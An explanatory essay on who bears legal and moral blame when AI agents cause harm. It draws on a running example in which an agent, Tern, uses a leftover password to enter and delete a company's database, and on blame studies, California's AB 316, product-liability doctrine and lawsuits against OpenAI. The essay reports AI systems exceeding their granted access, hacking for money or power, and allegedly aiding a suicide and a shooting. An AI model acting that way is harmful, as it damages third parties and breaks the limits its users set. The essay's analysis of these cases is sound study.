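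Other experiments suggest that people who blame an AI don't excuse its developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) starts with a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI and the user separately from 0 to 100. The average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

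Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 160 new participants. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants blamed the user much more than the AI, by 87 points to 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, they blamed the AI more, by 74 to 50. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, in order to gain power. Blame barely changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

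So people blame the user less and the AI more when the AI chooses the harmful method. The bookkeeper asked only for a cleared backlog, and Tern chose to use the password, so people who judged the case the same way would probably blame Tern more than her. That would be fair to the bookkeeper, but we don't yet know how they would judge Larkfield.

When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw it as a major cause of the harm, despite its distance from the hacking. They then rated the user as less of a cause, but their rating of the AI did not fall. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so arithmetic can't explain this pattern. It is some of the best evidence against a simple trade-off between the AI and its developer, at least when readers are reminded that the developer exists, though it concerns causation rather than blame.

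In another version, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model and a separate component that acts on its output. People saw the acting component as the greater cause. If Larkfield had supplied only the language model, and the bookkeeping-software firm had built the part that logs in to databases, people might put more of the blame on the firm for that reason alone.

People may also continue to hold someone responsible for work done with an AI. In an experiment from April 2026, blame moved towards the human member of a human–AI team. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but it doesn't help hold developers to account, since the person blamed may be someone like the bookkeeper.

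People may be more willing to make companies pay for harm than to blame them for it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey by Lima and colleagues in which people said that both developers and users should pay for harm that machines cause, but expected developers to pay more. So even if a company convinces the public that its AI is to blame, the public may still want the company to pay.

Apparent autonomy thus seems to move blame fairly reliably from users to AI systems, but the evidence that it moves blame away from companies is much weaker. Larkfield's statement may still deflect blame from the company by leaving it out, whether or not the statement makes Tern look like an agent. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people gave the developer a large role once the story included it, so a reader who never thinks of Larkfield may not blame it.

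### From vignettes to verdicts

These experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of invented events. A vignette lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it also presents as fact things that people would contest in a real dispute. In the story of the deleted data, Nguyen and colleagues told the mock jurors that the company could easily have built a feature that asked for permission before deleting files. In court, the company's lawyers would probably deny this, and experts would argue about it. Wording might matter more in such a dispute, because a statement that "the model unexpectedly used a password" can affect what people believe happened as well as whom they blame.

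Real jurors also discuss the case before deciding, so the juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault might have to defend that figure to the juror who thinks an AI does only what its maker allows. The mock jurors worked alone online for about 48 minutes. All had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of real juries, and had passed a comprehension test that led many others to give up.

Real jurors would also never assign a share of fault to the AI, because it doesn't appear on a verdict form. By asking participants to do so, Nguyen and colleagues may have made them think of the AI as a separate wrongdoer before asking what to do with its share. Jurors without that option might think of the AI as the company's product from the start, or they might blame the AI and give the company less fault without anybody noticing. To find out which, researchers would need a second group that divided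 the fault only between the humans and the company.

Real jurors may also start with a view about companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's finding that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured. In Tern's case the injured party is another company, so it's hard to guess how these attitudes would balance out.

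A more realistic test would show groups of mock jurors the same trial, with Larkfield's incident statement as an exhibit. Half the groups would read that "the model unexpectedly used a password", and half that "we released a model that used a password, and we had not tested for this". The jurors would then discuss the case and decide how much Larkfield should pay.

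## Whether autonomy, surprise or misuse excuses a company in law

If the company that lost its records sued, Larkfield's lawyers might offer three excuses: Tern acted on its own, nobody could have known it would do this, and the customer misused it by leaving a password in an old file. No company is known to have won with the first excuse, and California now forbids it. The second can still succeed, but usually only if a careful company could not have discovered that kind of danger. The third rarely clears a company completely unless the misuse was hard to foresee, though it can reduce the damages.

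### The AI acted on its own

The best-known attempt at the autonomy defence came from Air Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and in 2024 it awarded him $812.02, including fees.

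The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a BBC article saying Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". According to the ruling, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes at length, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". So the most famous statement of the autonomy defence is partly the tribunal's paraphrase. The airline's argument was odd even without that phrase, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

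The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. This reasoning would help Tern's victim only a little, because Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about the airline's own fares, whereas Tern broke into a system that had nothing to do with Larkfield. A small-claims tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

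California's legislature went further with Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026. When someone sues over harm from AI that the defendant developed, modified or used, "the defendant may not assert, that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the aim but feared that courts would read the bill too broadly. They worried that a judge might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. TechNet also warned that the bill risked creating strict liability. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability, and that opponents had not explained why a company should be able to escape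 liability by blaming its tool.

An amendment of 2 September 2025 answered the objection about evidence by stating that defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that other people were at fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, says that the Senate's amendments removed the opposition.

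Larkfield therefore could not argue in California that Tern's choice to use the password means Larkfield didn't cause the deletion. But it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent using a password this way. Both arguments might rely on the same evidence, such as records showing that nobody told Tern to log in to the database. A judge would have to let the jurors see those records but tell them not to use them to support the first argument.

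The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the bill as seeking to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the amended text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The text should prevail over the legislature's analysis, but a judge will probably have to decide how far defendants can still use that argument.

The analysis also concedes that the autonomy defence had never been tested in court. AI companies had instead relied on free speech, on the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, or on weaknesses in the victim's case. AB 316 therefore removed a defence that companies were barely using. Its supporters wanted to act before anyone used it, and they had some reason to worry. The Children's Advocacy Institute describes a complaint to Glimpse AI about a chatbot that had urged a user to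 die by suicide. The company declined to act and called moderating such talk "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts".

More recent cases could test the law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents "acting without human control" tried to hack a university's digital library and gained access to an Australian government health database. Four campaign groups filed it in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The campaign groups, rather than the companies, stress the agents' autonomy, because they see the loss of control as the companies' failure. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so it's unclear whether it would apply when campaign groups sue over attacks on other organisations.

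### Nobody could have known

Most legal systems give some weight to surprise, but how much depends on what the victim has to prove.

In a negligence case, foreseeability matters twice. The court first asks whether a reasonable company would have foreseen a risk and done more about it. It then asks whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct risky. A company that carelessly leaves a heavy box on a high shelf should pay if the box falls on someone, but probably not if a thief steals the box and hits someone with it.

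Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case from 1963, workers had left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. For Larkfield, as suggested earlier, the relevant kind of harm would be Tern using access that nobody meant to give it.

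The California Legislature's analysis gives an example similar to Tern's. A company, XYZ, markets its navigation software for driverless cars as extensively tested, but skipped construction-zone tests to save money. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The analysis treats this as foreseeable because roads often close. XYZ may not have expected its software to behave this way, but the tests it skipped would have given it more warning.

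Surprise is a weaker defense against a claim that a product's design is defective. California has two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Both tests depend more on the product than on the company's state of mind. If Larkfield could cheaply have blocked Tern from logging in to systems the customer had not named, Tern's design might be defective even if Larkfield had thought carefully about it. Many other states require the victim to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it.

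A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger. In California this covers dangers the company knew about and those it could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The company may therefore be liable even if nobody there had read the published research that revealed the danger, such as the finding about insecure code described earlier.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove carelessness. If the technology's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A developer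 that says nobody can explain why its model did something may therefore make the victim's case easier.

The directive still excuses a manufacturer for a surprise if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may choose not to allow this defence. Where it is allowed, the knowledge that counts includes anything discoverable after launch while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating its model can't rely only on what people knew on launch day.

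The word "objective" makes the defence narrow. In 1997 the European Court of Justice, interpreting the same defence in the older directive, held that the standard was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what was customary in its industry. In 2001 an English judge went further, in a case about patients who caught hepatitis C from donated blood. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags did. The judge ruled that the defence was unavailable because the risk was known. A German court had reached a similar result in 1995 in a case about an exploding bottle of mineral water.

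If courts apply this reasoning to AI, a developer that knows how often its chatbot fails can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which answers would be harmful. That defence would be available only for kinds of failure that nobody had yet discovered.

| Claim | What the victim has to show | When surprise helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable one would | A reasonable company would not have foreseen this kind of harm |
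| Design defect in California | The product was less safe than consumers expect, or its design caused harm and the company can't justify the risk | Seldom, because the court judges the product |
| Failure to warn in California | The company did not warn of a danger it knew about or could have known about | The best available knowledge would not have revealed the danger |
| EU directive | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect | The company proves that nobody could have discovered the defect |

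The directive wouldn't help the company that lost its records, however, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on negligence or some other national rule, where Larkfield's surprise would matter more. Someone whose family photographs Tern had deleted could therefore have a stronger claim than a company that lost years of accounts.

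### The user misused it

A closely watched case about misuse involves Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

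In its response, filed in November 2025 and quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI listed Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" as possible causes. It said he had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, discussing self-harm and getting around its safety measures. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also cited a provision telling users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts.

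OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT had caused the teen's death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors that began several years before he first used it. This argument is separate from misuse, and a court could accept it even if it found his use entirely foreseeable.

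The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act. In a longer version of the reply, quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he alleges that OpenAI twice changed its published rules for model behaviour to require ChatGPT to engage in conversations about self-harm.

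The claim that the use was unforeseeable is the hardest part of OpenAI's answer to defend, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's conversations for self-harm content, which suggests that OpenAI had foreseen such conversations well enough to build a detector for them. The 100 referrals to sources of help are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they also show that ChatGPT was designed to deal with this kind of conversation.

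But it would be unfair to treat the phrase as OpenAI's considered view of what it could have predicted. In a first answer, defendants usually list every defence they might want to use later, because they risk losing any they leave out.

A use that breaks a company's rules can still be foreseeable. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have expected it. Chair makers, for example, have to allow for people standing on chairs, even if a label says not to. Less extraordinary misuse can still count as the user's own fault and reduce the award in proportion. Relying on terms of use against a 16-year-old is also a problem, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

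The filing's tone differs sharply from that of OpenAI's candid blog post explaining ChatGPT's flattery. Admitting responsibility in a blog post has much smaller consequences than admitting it in a wrongful-death case. Both statements may be sincere, since the blog post is about a general tendency of a model and the filing is about what caused one death.

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases are before Judge Ethan Schulman, and their outcome still depends partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service,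 to which strict product liability would not apply. The families say that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. If OpenAI wins this point, the families will have to rely more on negligence, which depends more on what OpenAI could have foreseen.

The second case concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman whose husband died in it has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

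Unlike Adam Raine, the people who were shot had not agreed to any terms of use and were not using ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't accuse them of misusing it. But it can blame the gunman, who chose to commit the crime. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime unless it was foreseeable, and many do not require people to warn strangers about someone else's plans unless there is a special relationship. California's Supreme Court recognised such a relationship in 1976, when it ruled that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. It's far from obvious that a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users, though the argument is stronger if the chatbot discusses violence with them and the company's staff or systems have access to the conversations.

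The outcome may depend on what the gunman wrote. If he asked only about things that thousands of harmless people ask about, OpenAI has a strong excuse that it could not have known what he planned. If he described an attack and a place, OpenAI could have known, and missed it only because nobody there was looking.

The widow has since filed a response arguing that the constitutional protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit in August 2026. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, but their suits depend partly on what it told the public about its products.

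### Making the company that profits pay

All three excuses depend on the idea that a company should pay only if it had enough control or foresight. Another view is that a company should be liable for harm caused by whatever it profits from. Larkfield earns money every time Tern finishes a job, so it should also pay when Tern does damage, even if no one there could have prevented it.

The classic argument for making manufacturers pay without proof of carelessness comes from a 1944 California case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* A bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress, as she put it in a refrigerator. Most of the judges upheld her award by inferring that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought negligence should not matter. He argued that manufacturers can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot.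 An injury may also ruin the person who suffers it, whereas the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread it across its customers "as a cost of doing business". In 1963 Traynor wrote the opinion in which California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products.

Suppose Larkfield sells Tern to 50,000 firms for $2,000 a year each, and that even with every reasonable precaution, Tern does $2 million of damage a year to outsiders. Under negligence law, the outsiders bear all of that loss, and a small business that loses $100,000 may have to close. If Larkfield has to pay instead, it can spread the whole cost across its customers by charging each of them another $40 a year.

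Traynor's argument still rests partly on control, since one of his reasons is that manufacturers are better able to reduce hazards. An employer's liability for its employees comes closer to resting on benefit alone. If a delivery driver carelessly hits someone while working, the employer pays, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. In 1968 a US court applied this rule to a Coast Guard sailor who returned drunk to his ship in a dry dock. For no clear reason, he turned wheels that let in water, and the dock partly sank. The court held the government liable because damage by sailors going to and from their ship was characteristic of the government's activity, even though nobody could have predicted this particular act.

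Tern's break-in looks like a characteristic risk of releasing an agent that gets past obstacles. But employers generally aren't liable for what employees do outside their jobs, and the Assembly committee wondered whether owners of a "rogue" AI would argue that it had gone beyond its duties too, which would be the autonomy defence in another form. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees also requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and Tern can't legally commit one. A court would have to ask whether a human bookkeeper who used the same password would have been at fault.

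The Senate committee quoted one supporter of AB 316, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, as writing, "Those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks and responsibilities." Another supporter, the Children's Advocacy Institute, added that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so victims would get nothing if companies could shift the blame to it. It compared AI developers to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog.

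AB 316, the law the campaigners supported, is much weaker than this principle. They stressed that it would not make cases any easier to prove, and a careful developer that profits from a harmful AI may still owe nothing under it. California is stricter with dog owners than AB 316 is with AI developers, because it makes owners pay for bites even if they had no reason to think the dog was vicious.

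Opponents of broader liability say it would discourage innovation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Assembly committee that AB 316 would invite a "flood" of lawsuits and deter investment in an industry that pays more than $20 billion a year in taxes towards California's social programmes. That seems exaggerated for a law that removed one untested defence, but the objection is more serious against strict liability, because Larkfield doesn't receive all the value that Tern creates. If customers pay $2,000 for something worth $10,000 to them, and Tern does $3,000 of harm per customer, making Larkfield pay for the harm would cause it to lose money on a useful product. Larkfield could solve this by raising the price, unless competitors abroad sell similar agents without facing the same liability.

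Strict liability also gives Larkfield a reason to consider more carefully when to launch. Under negligence law, a company that takes every reasonable precaution usually pays nothing for the harm that remains. So if an early launch would earn $1 million and do $2 million of unavoidable damage to other people, Larkfield would have no financial reason to wait.

AI is harder to insure than bottles. Insurers can cover exploding bottles because the bottles explode one at a time. Larkfield's customers all use the same model, so one bad update could cause damage at thousands of them in one night. Insurers may charge a lot for this risk or refuse to cover it, and then only the largest developers could afford to operate. Users would face higher costs too. According to the California Legislature's analysis, even under AB 316, public agencies that use AI might have to pay more for insurance.

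Finally, strict liability may seem unfair to careful firms. If Larkfield had run the planted-password test, limited Tern's access and still had an unforeseeable incident, it would have to pay as though it had been careless. The usual reply is that the victim was careful too, and somebody has to bear the loss. Paying also isn't the same as being blamed, and a careful firm should have fewer incidents to pay for. But strict liability does little to answer the accusation of a double standard, because victims would be paid without the public necessarily learning whether Larkfield had taken care.

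### Dividing the cost

If liability follows benefit, Larkfield isn't the only company that should pay. The bookkeeping-software firm also made money from Tern, and it was the one that gave Tern access to old files.

AB 316 applies to both companies. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a law firm's guide, explains that the phrase "developed, modified, or used" covers everyone from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys it. The software firm can't argue that Tern acted on its own, even if the firm had little idea how Tern worked. Each company can still argue that the other was at fault.

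Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability in discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. Suppose an employer uses an AI hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants. If the developer trained the tool on biased records and ignored its own test results, most of the fault is the developer's. But the employer is mostly at fault if it used the tool for a kind of job the developer had warned against.

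Dividing liability this way is fair to the defendants, because neither pays for the other's mistakes. It's riskier for victims, who need a court to work out what happened between two companies whose records they have never seen. Mock jurors, as described earlier, don't divide fault very consistently. Victims can also lose money if one company can't pay, as in the example of the leaked manuscript. California generally avoids this by letting victims collect all their financial losses from any one of the companies at fault. If the software firm had gone bankrupt, Larkfield would owe Tern's victim all the financial losses and have to try to recover the firm's share itself.

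The companies can also use contracts to change who ultimately pays. Baker Botts advises businesses that use other companies' AI to check which side has promised to cover claims. It also advises them to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, since these are now the main evidence that they took reasonable care. Larkfield has most of the records of how it trained and tested Tern. If its standard contract made the software firm cover every claim, the firm would pay for choices it had no part in and might be unable to examine.

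## When a company's own claims are used against it

A customer who sues over an AI product can also rely on what the company said to sell it. If the company made a false promise, it may not be able to excuse itself by saying it was surprised, because it chose to promise something it hadn't checked.

Washington's Supreme Court applied this idea to Ford in 1932. Ford had advertised a windscreen that would not shatter under the hardest impact. A pebble broke one, and the driver, Baxter, lost an eye. The court let him sue Ford even though he had bought the car from a dealer. When Ford later offered to prove that nobody made a better windscreen, the court held that this was irrelevant, because Ford should have made sure its statement was true before making it.

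### From praise to liability

The most direct legal claim is for breach of an *express warranty*, a promise or statement of fact about a product that becomes part of the bargain. The buyer doesn't have to show that the seller was careless or used the word "warranty". In the 1963 case in which California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability, a piece of wood had flown out of a power tool and hit the tool's owner on the head. The court also said the jury could have treated the manufacturer's brochure claims about sturdy construction as warranties. If Larkfield had advertised that "Tern never logs in to a system you haven't named", the bookkeeping-software firm could make a similar claim. But American warranty rules cover sales of goods, and it's unclear how far they apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

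*Misrepresentation* covers false statements of fact that cause a loss to someone who relies on them. For fraud, the speaker must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true. If a manager had seen Tern use a planted password and approved that advertisement anyway, Larkfield might have committed fraud. If the marketing team had never asked the engineers, the software firm could still allege negligent misrepresentation.

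Consumer-protection law is easier for a state to use. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a statement or omission is deceptive under Florida law if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

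Finally, advertising can influence whether a court finds a product's design defective. Some courts judge a design by what ordinary consumers expect, and advertisements help form those expectations. If Larkfield's advertisement showed a bookkeeper going home while Tern worked through the night, customers would reasonably expect that nobody had to watch Tern.

### Where puffery ends

Companies often reply that nobody should take their boasts literally. Courts call vague praise *puffery* and don't enforce it, on the theory that reasonable people don't rely on it. A rough test is whether anyone could prove the statement false. In a 1997 case about grass seed advertisements, a US appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but "50% less mowing" as a factual claim, because someone could measure the difference.

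An extravagant claim can still be binding. In an English case reported in 1893, a company had offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed. Louisa Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and asked for the money, but the company called the offer a mere puff. The court made the company pay, partly because the advertisement also said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere.

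Context can also make a claim misleading. In 2000 another US appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was only an opinion by itself, but became misleading when the company ran it alongside ads comparing its sauce and dough with competitors'. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

By these standards, Larkfield would be using puffery if it called Tern "a tireless colleague" and making a factual claim if it said Tern "can work alone for a whole day." "Safe" is harder to classify because it could mean only that the company cares about safety, but a parent may take it to mean that a child can use the product unsupervised.

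### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's parental controls page, which includes the words "Built with safety in mind", and that Florida's reply begins with "Not so."

The complaint includes ten claims, among them deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud. The table compares four of the statements Florida quotes with OpenAI's warnings and limits, and gives a rough judgement of how a court might classify each statement.

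| OpenAI's statement | OpenAI's warning or limit | Fact or puffery? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Its 2023 report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes | Probably puffery, because it describes an aim |
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Its terms require under-18s to have a parent's permission | Unclear: "helps" promises little, but "by default" suggests that parents needn't do anything |
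| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks | Its terms do not promise accurate output | Fact, because a test could disprove it |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman) | A notice in ChatGPT tells users that it can make mistakes | Probably puffery, though it encourages people to trust the answers |

The claim about data science would be the easiest of the four to test, but Florida offers no evidence that it was false. Its examples of unreliability are about other things, such as invented court cases, bad tax advice and misrepresented news. The news example comes from the study mentioned earlier, which covered several companies' assistants and not just ChatGPT. Florida mainly targets the safety claims, which are the vaguest.

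Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day and did one week of safety evaluation instead of the months the model needed. If Florida can prove this, any statement that implied thorough testing would be hard to defend as puffery, because OpenAI knew how much testing it had done.

### Disclaimers and advertisements

In its terms of use in 2025, OpenAI said that it provided its services "as is" and did not guarantee accurate output. It also told users to check answers and not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI has relied on its terms in its defence against the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's parents.

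These terms protect OpenAI less than they seem to. Under American sales law, a general disclaimer usually can't cancel a specific promise that contradicts it, although a seller may be able to keep earlier advertising out of the case if the contract says it is the whole agreement. In a deception case, the court considers the overall impression on consumers, so a disclaimer helps only if people would notice and understand it. Florida cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run farms, fix cars and plan self-care, and alleges that they don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also points out that people can use ChatGPT without an account, and so before seeing any terms.

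OpenAI's best answer is probably the notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes," which people can see while they are using it. Most people have also heard that chatbots make things up. But this answers complaints about reliability better than complaints about safety, because a parent who reads the notice will probably think of wrong dates, not of a chatbot helping a child plan a suicide.

Florida also uses OpenAI's warnings against it. It cites the 2023 warning about advice on crimes as proof that OpenAI has known for years that its product advises users on how to commit dangerous acts. This overstates the warning, because OpenAI wrote that the model *may* do this when given unsafe input, then described its methods for making it less likely. The warning does show that OpenAI had foreseen the general danger, but it's weaker evidence that OpenAI knew a later product was unsafe for teenagers.

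Florida's use of Altman's remarks about the end of the world is even less convincing. He made one of them in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT existed, and he was talking about AI in general. That remark is very weak evidence of what he knew about the risks to a teenager using GPT-4o.

To prove fraud, Florida needs both OpenAI's boasts and evidence of what the company knew. A company that boasts without knowing of a danger may be careless but not fraudulent, and disclosing a known danger deceives no one. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes negligence, which may be enough for a penalty under Florida's consumer law, but fraud normally requires more.

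OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to its safety work. It acknowledged that this "will not bring a child back" but said it was committed to getting this right, as quoted in Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users*.

So far the courts have decided only where to hear the case. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida's reference to a federal children's privacy statute raised questions of federal law. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction and returned the case to state court.

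Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI and Altman have "publicly endorsed" such an order by calling for limits on AI. But a company can support a rule that also binds its competitors and still oppose one that applies only to itself. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

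### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states coordinated the suits, and large parts of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety about products that were harmful. They also say it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable".

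Some of the claims the states object to are less obvious than advertisements. They accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through its original non-profit status, a broken promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ or 13+ age rating it gave its app. The age rating is a good claim to challenge because parents use it to make decisions and it's hard to dismiss as a boast. They also cite what OpenAI admitted about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

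The suits rely on somewhat different laws. Iowa invokes its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

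In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that "while no system can be perfect", it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. "Industry-leading" is probably puffery, but anyone could check whether other products lack these protections. Even if ChatGPT is safer than its competitors, it could still be less safe than OpenAI told parents it was.

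OpenAI has also argued in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That argument may not help it much here. It could defeat a claim about defective design, but Florida's law on deceptive practices covers services as well as goods. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, makes the broader point in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an exemption for AI.

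No court appears to have ruled on the main accusations in any of the nine suits.

### The Autopilot verdict

A jury has already reached a verdict in a similar dispute over Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

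In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla* and McGee responsible for the rest. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

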